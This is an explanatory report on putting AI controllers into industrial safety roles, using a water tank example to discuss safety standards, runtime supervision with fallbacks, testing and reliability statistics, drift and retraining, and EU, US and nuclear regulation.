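| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A model helps engineers design a wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A model runs the pump and changes how often water reaches the switch |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model forecasts electricity bills on an isolated computer |

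The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods. For Class III, TR 5469 identified no methods that would reduce the risk enough. A linear rule with hand-chosen coefficients can be Class I, and so can the software libraries beneath a neural network, but the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

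Most of the controllers described so far would probably fall under level C, since they run the process while a separate system protects it. At levels A to C, the scheme requires engineers to finish training before use, which excludes a controller that keeps learning while it runs the pump. A Class III model also has no accepted route at level C, even with a working switch behind it.

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, keeps the same title and is meant to set them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements, including for ordinary safety functions that protect a system using AI, such as the one the tank's switch performs. ISO/IEC closed voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, on 11 April 2026.

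Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, which replaces the 2010 edition, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The new edition clarifies how its scope relates to AI, and IEC lists a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems in the software part. A draft published under the same title by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft has no equivalent provision for Class III software, though a safety integrity level (SIL) can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

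### Checking each action before it happens

Runtime assurance lets an unproven controller run a process under the supervision of a simple program that engineers can verify. TR 5469 includes supervision within safe limits among its control measures, along with ways to detect when to switch to something else. For the tank, the program could repeat these steps every minute:

1. Read the level from a sensor that the AI controller doesn't use, and add 5 cm for measurement error.
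2. Take the pump's present flow or the flow the AI proposes, whichever is larger, and assume that the outlet has jammed, so all the water stays in the tank.
3. Calculate how high the water could get before the fallback takes effect. Allow two minutes, one until the next check and one for the pump to respond.
4. If that level is no higher than 2.30 m, let the AI's command through. Otherwise, switch to the conventional proportional rule.

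With the flow in cubic metres an hour, a command passes if

reading + 0.05 + 2 × flow / 600 ≤ 2.30.

At the full flow of 30, the AI keeps control as long as the reading is no higher than 2.15 m. Suppose the outlet jams at 2.00 m and the AI's command stays at full flow. The readings of 2.05, 2.10 and 2.15 m pass the check. The reading of 2.20 m fails it, and the program switches to the fallback. The pump takes a minute to respond, so the reading reaches 2.25 m, and the proportional rule then keeps the pump off. If the sensor reads 5 cm low, the actual water level is 2.30 m, exactly at the limit.

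The program is easy to verify because it contains one line of arithmetic. Whenever a command passes, the fallback will still have enough time to act after the next check, so the same argument covers every minute that follows. Engineers can rely on this argument without understanding the neural network, but they need correct values for the pump's maximum flow, the sensor's error and the response time.

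Time is often the tightest of these constraints. If the readings arrive a minute late, the AI must stop using full flow when the level reaches 2.10 m. If the program checks only every five minutes, that limit falls to 1.95 m, which is below the normal set point, so the AI could never use full flow there. The method cannot protect a process that becomes dangerous faster than its fallback can respond.

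Accurate measurements matter just as much. If the program reads a sensor that has stuck at 1.94 m, it will approve every command while the tank fills. The fallback needs a working sensor too, since the proportional rule would use the same wrong reading as the AI. In that case, engineers might set the pump's flow to match the outflow meter's reading and send someone to measure the depth.

The fallback must also be able to keep the process within its limits. A similar check could stop the AI from emptying the tank, but if firefighters draw 60 cubic metres an hour and the pump can deliver only 30, the level falls 5 cm a minute whichever controller is running. The program can guarantee that the level stays in range only for the demands that engineers assumed.

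A fallback that nobody uses may not work when needed, because valves stick and settings that suited the plant three years ago may no longer do so. A plant could run its fallback on a schedule to find these faults early, just as it tests a high-level switch. When the fallback takes over, it should start from the pump's present flow to avoid a sudden jump, as Google's cooling system does. It should also keep control until the level is well inside the safe range, or the two controllers may swap back and forth every minute.

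Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, in *AI and Critical Systems*, expected a different kind of fallback, an ensemble of AI models that keeps making decisions if one fails. They also wanted models to detect when their outputs are uncertain and alert an operator. An ensemble would help if one model crashed, but it is weak protection against a situation missing from the training data, because all the models may make the same mistake, and a model that is wrong but reports high confidence won't alert anybody.

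### How much protection does an operator add?

An operator protects the plant only if there is time to act. Checking the flow meters takes five minutes. A small surplus leaves 20 minutes between the high alarm and the switch, so the operator is a useful layer of protection against that fault. A jammed outlet leaves only four minutes, which is too short for the operator to count as protection.

Other alarms take up part of the same 20 minutes. If four alarms arrive together and each takes five minutes, the operator finishes the last one just as the time runs out. In a barrage like the one at Milford Haven, an operator would fall behind within minutes. CISA lists mistaken AI alarms as a separate risk because they distract operators and can lead to further human error.

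Having an operator approve every action is often impractical. A controller that proposes a new flow every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. At five minutes per check, checking them would take all 24 hours. At 30 seconds per check, it would take 2.4 hours a day, and if one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, the operator would approve good ones for nearly a year, on average, before seeing a dangerous one. By then, the operator would be unlikely to still read them carefully. Google's operators found that even applying recommendations by hand was too much work.

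Buncefield's supervisors missed a stuck gauge for two and a half hours, and nearly all the operators interviewed about Taum Sauk had missed months of erratic graphs. Neither site used AI, and two disasters can't show how often people miss such signs, but they do show that a person in the control room won't always catch a false reading. Operators can also dismiss a real alarm, since with about 160 false alarms for each real one, dismissing an alarm is nearly always right.

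Manual skill is harder to assess. Software has run the Yokkaichi distillation column for more than four years, so a recently hired operator could have little or no experience adjusting its valves by hand. That operator would have to take over when the software failed, probably in bad weather or during some other upset, when the job is hardest. Regular manual shifts would preserve the skill but reduce the energy savings.

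### Running by hand for more than 48 hours

A plant that loses its control software may need manual operation for days. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to the blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. That blog took the figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, published on 17 November 2026.

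The figure does not appear in SANS's survey for the previous year, described in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). It more likely comes from the 2026 survey, which Christopher (2026) presented in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* on 10 November, a week before the coalition's report. Without the wording of the question, it is hard to know what "fully" meant to respondents. In 2023, 56% of organisations told the SANS Institute that they had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Both results can be right, since a plan may cover only part of a plant or only a few hours.

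Two days is often not long enough to recover from a security incident. In the 2025 survey of 330 professionals, 22% had suffered an incident in the past year. Christopher found that more than half of those incidents took at least two days to fix after containment, and 19% took over a month. Not all of them required manual operation, since only 40% disrupted the plant's work. Only a third of respondents said their organisations tested or simulated recovery of their operational technology, and 16% said they never formally tested their resilience plans.

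### The case for more automation

Automation is often the better choice when the action is clear and time is short. A tank's high-level switch responds in seconds at any hour, however many other alarms are sounding. A simple automatic balance check could have exposed the false readings at Buncefield and Taum Sauk. A plant that keeps a task manual accepts the risk that a tired or overloaded operator will make a mistake.

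This argument is strongest for simple, fixed automation. There is less evidence that learned controllers outperform people. Yokogawa published no controlled comparison with manual operation, and Luo and colleagues compared AI with conventional rules, not with operators. None of these tests measured how the AI would handle an emergency that was absent from its training.

The balance between the risk of using AI for safety and the risk of not using it may shift. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, discussed both risks in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list. Kindermann wrote that anyone using AI in a safety role today would have to explain why they took the risk, but could also imagine having to defend a decision not to use AI after an accident that it would have prevented.

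Until then, a plant can give each decision to an automatic device or a person, whichever is better placed to make it. In the tank, the switch stops the pump automatically. The operator then has to find out whether the outlet has jammed or a sensor has failed, and decide how to keep the town supplied in the meantime, because no fixed rule can settle these questions in advance.

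## What testing should come before and after a model is given control?

Before a plant lets a model make any decisions, engineers need evidence of how it behaves, most of it collected while the model can't do any harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a typical order: tests on past data the model hasn't seen, stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin, operation alongside the existing controller, a small live deployment and then full deployment. A plant would also test the model with real control hardware before connecting it to the process, as CISA recommends.

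### Past data

Engineers start by training the model on part of the plant's records and testing it on the rest. If they choose the test readings at random, a reading from 10:01 can fall between training readings from 10:00 and 10:02, so a model that has only memorised the morning looks accurate. Splitting the records by time avoids this. The tank's engineers could train on January to September and test on October to December, leaving out a day in between so that no 24-hour context window covers both periods.

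Splitting the data by machine tests whether the model works on equipment it hasn't seen. Wen and Chen divided their 100 simulated jet engines into five groups of 20 and tested each group with models fitted to the other 80 engines. They kept all of an engine's windows in the same group because overlapping windows from one engine are nearly identical. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) similarly keeps the data from each episode of shading on a set of solar panels together.

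Even with a careful split between training and test data, the results apply only to the plant and period recorded. All the faults in the solar data came from one plant within 100 days, and the study warns against expecting the same performance elsewhere. Past data also can't show what would have happened with the model in charge, because the old controller was running the plant. Before moving on, engineers should check that the model beats the existing alarms and a simple baseline, such as linear regression, on data that nobody used to design it. If they have used that data to choose between versions of the model, they need fresh test data.

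### Simulation

A simulator lets the model act and can reproduce faults such as jammed outlets and burst mains on demand. But the results apply to the real plant only as far as the simulator resembles it. For example, the learned policy for an energy system saved money in simulation but not on the real equipment.

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detection methods on two real pilot-scale distillation processes. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulation, and no method was consistently best.

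*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on recordings from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant in some nuclear reactor designs. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both, scaled to each process's normal range, and allowed a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day with a reading every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best classical detector and the best neural network flagged.

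| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Noise and lost precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replayed readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One of the neural networks flagged every drifting reading in simulation but only one in ten on the real process. The ranking of the detectors carried over somewhat better. At this false alarm rate, the rank correlation between the two processes was 0.65, where 1 means an identical order, but about 22% of pairs of detectors switched order. Blakely calls the association positive but not statistically secure. A simulator may therefore help engineers choose which detectors to try, but it's a poor guide to how many faults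 those detectors will catch.

The two processes also differ in ways unrelated to simulation, so the study can't isolate its effect. The loop ran steadily in 96.4% of the labelled stretches and never started up or shut down in the record. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in a plant that often changes state. The test data came from within the training period, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform under drift.

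### Injected faults and proofs

Real faults are too rare to test a detector thoroughly, so engineers inject artificial ones. The easiest way is to alter recorded readings, but the recorded controller can't respond to the change. If engineers add 30 cm to the tank's recorded level, the recording still shows the pump delivering 24 cubic metres an hour, whereas a live controller would have slowed it. Blakely's changes to valve commands and set points have the same limitation.

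A simulator can include the controller's response if its pump and tank behave like the real ones. Engineers can check this with a small experiment, raising the pump's flow from 24 to 30 for ten minutes. If the town's demand stays at 24, the level should rise by 10 cm. If the simulated level rises by 10 cm but the real one rises by 8, the simulator is missing something, and engineers should find out what before they trust its results for emergencies.

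Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property in every case its description allows. Engineers could prove, for example, that the one-line program supervising the tank's AI controller keeps the water at or below 2.30 m. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that such a proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not the product itself. The tank's proof assumes that the pump delivers at most 30 cubic metres an hour. If a contractor later installs a pump that delivers 40, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the water can reach 2.33 m.

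### From real hardware to real authority

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's actual PLC to a simulated tank. This exposes mistakes in timing, communication and units. If the model sends a flow of 24 cubic metres an hour and the PLC reads it as 24 litres a second, the PLC's target becomes 86 cubic metres an hour and the pump runs flat out. Engineers can also unplug sensors, delay messages and crash the model's computer. The model should not move to the next stage of testing until the fallback takes over correctly every time. The test can't reveal errors in the tank simulation, because no real water is involved.

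Next the model runs in "shadow mode" beside the live plant. It receives real readings and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller keeps running the pump. This gives engineers their first reliable count of false alarms per day, if the trial lasts long enough to include storms, maintenance and pump starts. But the trial can't show the results of the model's decisions, because the plant never acts on them. If the model would have pumped 28 cubic metres an hour when the controller pumped 24, the log records the disagreement but not which rate was better. Engineers should be able to explain every large disagreement before they give the model any control.

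With limited authority, the model might choose a set point between 1.95 and 2.05 m on weekdays, when engineers are on site. To compare it fairly with the old controller, the engineers could alternate the two by day, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling systems. This stage provides the first evidence of how the real plant responds to the model. Good results within 5 cm of the usual level are weak evidence of how the model would run the tank at 1.80 m, so each wider range needs its own trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full deployment only after the team has tested both its monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old controller.

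### Why can't testing rule out rare failures?

Even a perfect trial leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and the failures are independent. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is

λ = 3/T.

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, the minimum for SIL 2, takes about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. If the controller fails once during the trial, 95% confidence requires 4.7 million hours.

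By this measure, the four trouble-free years that ENEOS reports for its distillation column rule out only failure rates above about one every 16 months. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows nothing else about a system can give it only even odds of running without failure for as long as it already has.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

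A hundred tanks running the same software could accumulate three million hours of testing in 3.4 years, if their conditions were similar. Simulation could be faster. The tank's controller makes 180 million decisions in three million hours, so a simulator that took 0.1 seconds for each would finish in seven months. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that accelerated tests can work for slow systems, but note that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. And if the simulation never includes a burst water main, even 340 simulated years won't show how the controller would handle one.

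The 3/T rule also depends on conditions that plants rarely meet in full. According to Ladkin, the inputs during the trial must have the same distribution as those in future use, and the testers must detect every failure, including any that something else masks. If the tank's conventional controller corrects for a bad command from the AI, the operator may see nothing wrong, but the testers must still count the command as a failure. Ladkin also describes software whose developer was sure it didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

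Most of the tank's 1,440 decisions a day repeat the same quiet conditions, so they are not independent tests either. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a nuclear plant's protection system to show that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. Their related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim.

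A simple protective device is much easier to test. Showing that the tank's high-level switch fails less than once in 100 demands takes about 300 successful demands, which technicians could complete in 50 hours at ten minutes each. These tests would check the wiring and logic but not whether the switch will rust over the next year, so the annual test is still necessary.

### What should engineers measure?

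Engineers can use the same arithmetic to decide how many faults to inject. If a detector catches all 30 injected faults of one type, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of such faults. Waiting for 30 real faults would take more than eight years at the tank's rate of one every 100 days, even counting all types together.

The requirements in this table are examples for the tank, and another plant would need its own.

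| Measure | Test | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults by type | Inject 30 each of leaks, jammed outlets, drifting sensors and stuck sensors | No missed jams, and at most two misses of any other type |
| False alarms per day | Count them in shadow mode | Fewer than one a week |
| Calibration in each operating regime | Compare 90% intervals with readings in steady running, pump starts and storms | 85 to 95% of readings inside the interval in each regime |
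| Delay to detection | Time from the start of an injected fault to the alarm | Two minutes for a jammed outlet, which can bring water to the switch in ten |
| Missing or stuck sensors | Disconnect or freeze each sensor in turn | The software marks the reading as bad and doesn't act on it |
| Handover to fallback | Stop the AI at different levels and flows | The fallback takes over within a minute, without a jump in flow |

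Engineers should set the alarm threshold before they take these measurements and not change it between them. Otherwise they could report few missed faults at a low threshold and few false alarms at a high one, even though the detector doesn't achieve both at any single threshold.

Averaging results over fault types can hide a serious weakness. One of Blakely's detectors, which detects changes in how fast readings move, ranked sensors stuck at a fixed value as less anomalous than healthy ones because a stuck sensor has no noise. PCA, which uses the values themselves, separated the same stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. The solar models also missed a larger share of uniform and intermittent shading than of constant partial shading.

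### After the model takes control

A model that passed every test can still become less accurate through drift. The solar study lists dirt, ageing and the seasons as reasons to monitor for it. For the tank, about 144 of the 1,440 readings a day should fall outside the model's 90% intervals. If 300 a day fall outside them for several days in a row, the model no longer fits the plant. Because feedback can hide a drifting sensor, engineers also need an independent check, such as measuring the depth by hand once a month.

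The plant should decide before deployment when it will limit or withdraw the model's control, while nobody is under pressure to keep the model running. After two days with more than 300 readings outside the intervals, the plant might narrow the model's set-point range to 1.95–2.05 m. If the supervising program steps in twice in a week, the tank might stay on its fallback until an engineer finds the cause. The model should then go through shadow mode again before it regains control, because an uneventful day on the fallback doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem.

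These rules depend on logs that should record, for each action, the readings the model received, its forecast and interval, the action it chose, the version of the model and whether another system overrode it. Overrides reveal errors that were caught before they affected the process. Without the version number, engineers can't tell which version of the model failed.

### When does retraining invalidate the evidence?

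Retraining can correct drift. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators count it among AI's potential benefits because a model could improve rapidly with new experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. But retraining also replaces the model that engineers tested. Under *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software.

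Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable the program may become. They see only one way to regain confidence, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If a plant retrains its model every month, each version runs for at most a month. Even if a version runs that whole month without a failure, the 3/T rule excludes only failure rates above about one in ten days.

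Some of the earlier evidence still applies. The proof for the tank's supervising program doesn't depend on the neural network, and the hardware tests remain valid if the connections and units are the same. The old model's record may also help in assessing the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, accept that an older system's failures can inform the assessment of its successor, although they find this harder to justify for software than for mechanical equipment.

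The tests for missed faults, false alarms and calibration need repeating whenever the model changes. Engineers can keep a library of injected faults and every real fault the plant has had, and run each new version on it. They should compare versions by fault type, since a model with a better average may no longer detect stuck sensors. The new version can then run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control.

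A new alarm threshold or a supplier's software update can change a detector's behaviour as much as retraining does. Some detectors adjust their thresholds after every reading. Engineers can't approve each value, but they can test the adjustment rule and limit how far it may move the threshold without their approval. A plant that can't repeat its tests every month should retrain less often and keep the last approved version ready to reinstall.

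## What do official guidance and law require?

Few laws specify how a plant must test or limit an AI controller. In the United States, most official advice on AI in infrastructure is voluntary, and the binding rules for reactors, power grids and water systems mostly predate it. The European Union has a binding law written for AI, but its requirements for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

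### Guidance from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, including CISA, published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. The guidance has four principles: understanding AI and its risks, considering whether it suits the plant, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes.

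Under the second principle, operators should check whether an established tool would do the job before buying AI. In a fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a system, it sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. The agencies also ask operators to compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur.

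The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This doesn't rule out a system like the one at Yokkaichi, which sets valves without anyone approving each move. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in, which is more practical than having an operator approve every action.

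Plants should also set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The guidance contains no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network over designs that give an AI system lasting access to that network. Such a design, like a data diode, suits a cloud model that only monitors the plant but not one that changes set points.

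The agencies' firmest judgement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false information. Language models have become much more capable since the agencies wrote this, but using one in a safety function would still require measuring its failure rate.

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA therefore advises buyers to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features, identify where the models run and let the operator turn features off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action.

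According to its disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements and following it is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly aimed at IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, but all three concern protecting AI from attack, so following them would not ensure that a controller keeps the tank from overflowing.

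### NIST's planned profile

NIST may eventually fill part of this gap. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April that the agency would adapt its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds, to critical infrastructure. The resulting profile should help operators describe what they need from an AI system in terms a supplier can act on.

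The concept note's examples include a plant monitor that resists manipulated inputs and checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it. They also include an optimisation system that degrades gracefully when conditions worsen and alerts its supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also plan to cover deterministic behaviour, where the same inputs always produce the same output, and the problems of old equipment. These are aims, and the note contains no tests or limits that a plant could apply today.

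A draft does not appear to have followed. NIST's AI programme page, NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, lists a separate evaluation framework open for comment but no draft profile as of 30 September 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term for AI that an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the day before.)

### When is a system high-risk under the EU AI Act?

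The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases a company's duties mainly on what its AI system is for. One way a system can count as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III. The list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

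- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property; or
- its failure or malfunction endangers them.

AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which dates from May, before the final wording. The draft lists six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for essential maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and supervising another system that does one of these jobs. In each case, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup could prevent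 the harm.

The European Commission adds a condition that could exclude many smaller plants. A system is high-risk under this entry only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", which national governments designate under a separate directive. The same detector on the same kind of tank could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in another, if only the first town's water company had been designated. Suppliers may not know which customers have been designated, so the Commission suggests that a water company could require compliance in its contract without revealing its status.

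The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls these combined conditions a "narrow gateway", though it may not stay this narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Testing the definition on the tank

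The table applies these rules to different versions of the tank's AI, assuming the water company is a critical entity. The classifications are inferences from the law and the draft guidelines, since no court has ruled on systems like these.

| System | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that warns the operator, alongside conventional alarms | Probably not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |
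| Detector that replaces the high-level alarm | Probably high-risk | The plant relies on it to detect a dangerous level |
| Model that moves the set point between 1.80 and 2.20 m | Probably not high-risk | It saves electricity, and a mistake costs five minutes' supply |
| Model that drives the pump directly | Unclear | Its purpose is not safety, but its failure could empty the tank |
| Learned model that trips the pump | Probably high-risk | Its purpose is to prevent an overflow |
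| Ordinary high-level switch | Outside the Act | It isn't AI |

The advisory detector is the hardest to classify because the European Commission's examples support different classifications. On its AI Act help site, the Commission does not treat a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage as high-risk, because the system is only one precaution among several and a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But that reasoning doesn't cover missed faults. Operators who rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves, much as Buncefield's supervisors waited for an alarm before they acted.

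By contrast, the Commission counts both an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as safety components. These systems also produce information that someone else acts on. The best way to reconcile the examples is to ask how much the plant depends on the system, which is close to HSE's test for whether an alarm belongs to a safety instrumented system.

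Maintenance tools are also hard to classify. The draft guidelines accept that detecting worn parts can be a safety function, but exclude a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because the pipelines' existing safety systems work independently of it.

For the set-point controller, the engineers' limits matter more than the model. If they widened the range until a wrong set point could empty the tank, the company would find it harder to argue that a failure would endanger nobody. The final law may also be stricter than the draft. The European Commission would not classify a grid-imbalance forecasting system as high-risk, because its errors could affect grid stability but are only indirectly linked to harm. The European Union's new rule on failures that endanger health and safety doesn't contain the word "direct", so the Commission may have to revise some examples.

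An automatic trip is easier to classify, since the draft lists a safe stop in a dangerous condition as an example of a safety function. The tank's independent switch doesn't by itself keep the learned trip out of the high-risk class, though the company might argue that the switch makes the trip only an extra. The European Commission classes a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes that system as an additional safety component.

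AI used only for cybersecurity is outside the infrastructure entry. Le and Stadler's agent resets computers when it suspects an intruder, and it can also reset the PLC that controls a tank. The agent would seem to fit this exclusion, but the rule on dangerous failures might apply to it if a mistaken reset could endanger people.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The supplier must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The Act sets no minimum score, so a buyer still has to examine the measurement method, including whether the supplier used point adjustment.

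Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system and its surroundings, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. Cybersecurity includes protection against poisoned training data and against inputs altered to cause mistakes.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. For the tank, a stop button alone would be a poor way to comply, because stopping the pump is unsafe during some faults.

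Other duties cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation and logs. For infrastructure systems, the supplier can normally check its own compliance without an outside assessor. The operator of the plant that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A water company that trains its own detector and puts it into service also takes on the supplier's duties. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

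Retraining requires a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A detector could probably adjust its alarm threshold within documented limits without a new assessment, which gives engineers a legal as well as a technical reason to set such limits.

### When the EU rules apply

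The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk infrastructure systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Its rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. These dates come from *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing last updated in October 2026.

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one such standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

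According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, most AI Act requirements will apply to AI in machinery, including some plant equipment, through the EU's Machinery Regulation rather than directly. The Commission has to add the relevant requirements to that regulation, and they will apply from 2 August 2028.

### Nuclear plants, power grids and state laws

Binding rules already restrict what AI can do in nuclear plants. US regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been overhauling its rules since a presidential order in May 2025. In Britain, a nuclear site's licence requires a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe, and the operator has to justify modifications to the plant. The safety case would need to cover an AI controller as it does any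 other equipment.

The 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators adds no legal requirements. It advises companies to apply existing nuclear safety practice to AI as far as possible and to manage a model throughout its life. It considers a system's autonomy separately from the consequences of its failure, so a highly autonomous system whose failure would be trivial may need less scrutiny than one that only advises a reactor's operators.

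The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for North American power grids. These become mandatory in the US once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and utilities that break them can face large fines. The standards cover the high-voltage network and its power stations, but generally not local distribution. Control rooms that direct the network must have certified operators, and utilities must authorise and document software changes on important control systems.

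NERC wrote these rules for control systems in general, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation. A new version of a forecasting program is clearly a software change, but it is less clear whether retraining the weights of an existing program counts as one. A cautious utility would treat both as changes and test them.

US federal rules for water systems are much lighter. A 2018 law, which applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, requires them to assess their risks, including those to automated controls, and to prepare an emergency plan. It doesn't set performance standards for AI controllers.

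Montana is one of the few states to have legislated directly on AI that controls infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's use of computing from government restriction, but it also requires organisations that use AI to control a critical facility, in whole or in part, to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The words "in part" probably cover a model that changes a tank's set point, but not one that only displays a forecast. The duty is light, since a company could consider a framework carefully and still adopt few of its recommendations.

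### Should the rules be binding?

The case for binding rules is that a plant's neighbours and customers bear much of the harm if its AI fails but have no say in how carefully the plant tests it. EU lawmakers took this view when they made the AI Act mandatory. Voluntary advice also tends to reach the organisations that are already careful. For years, agencies have recommended testing the recovery of operational technology, yet most respondents to the 2025 SANS survey did not report doing it.

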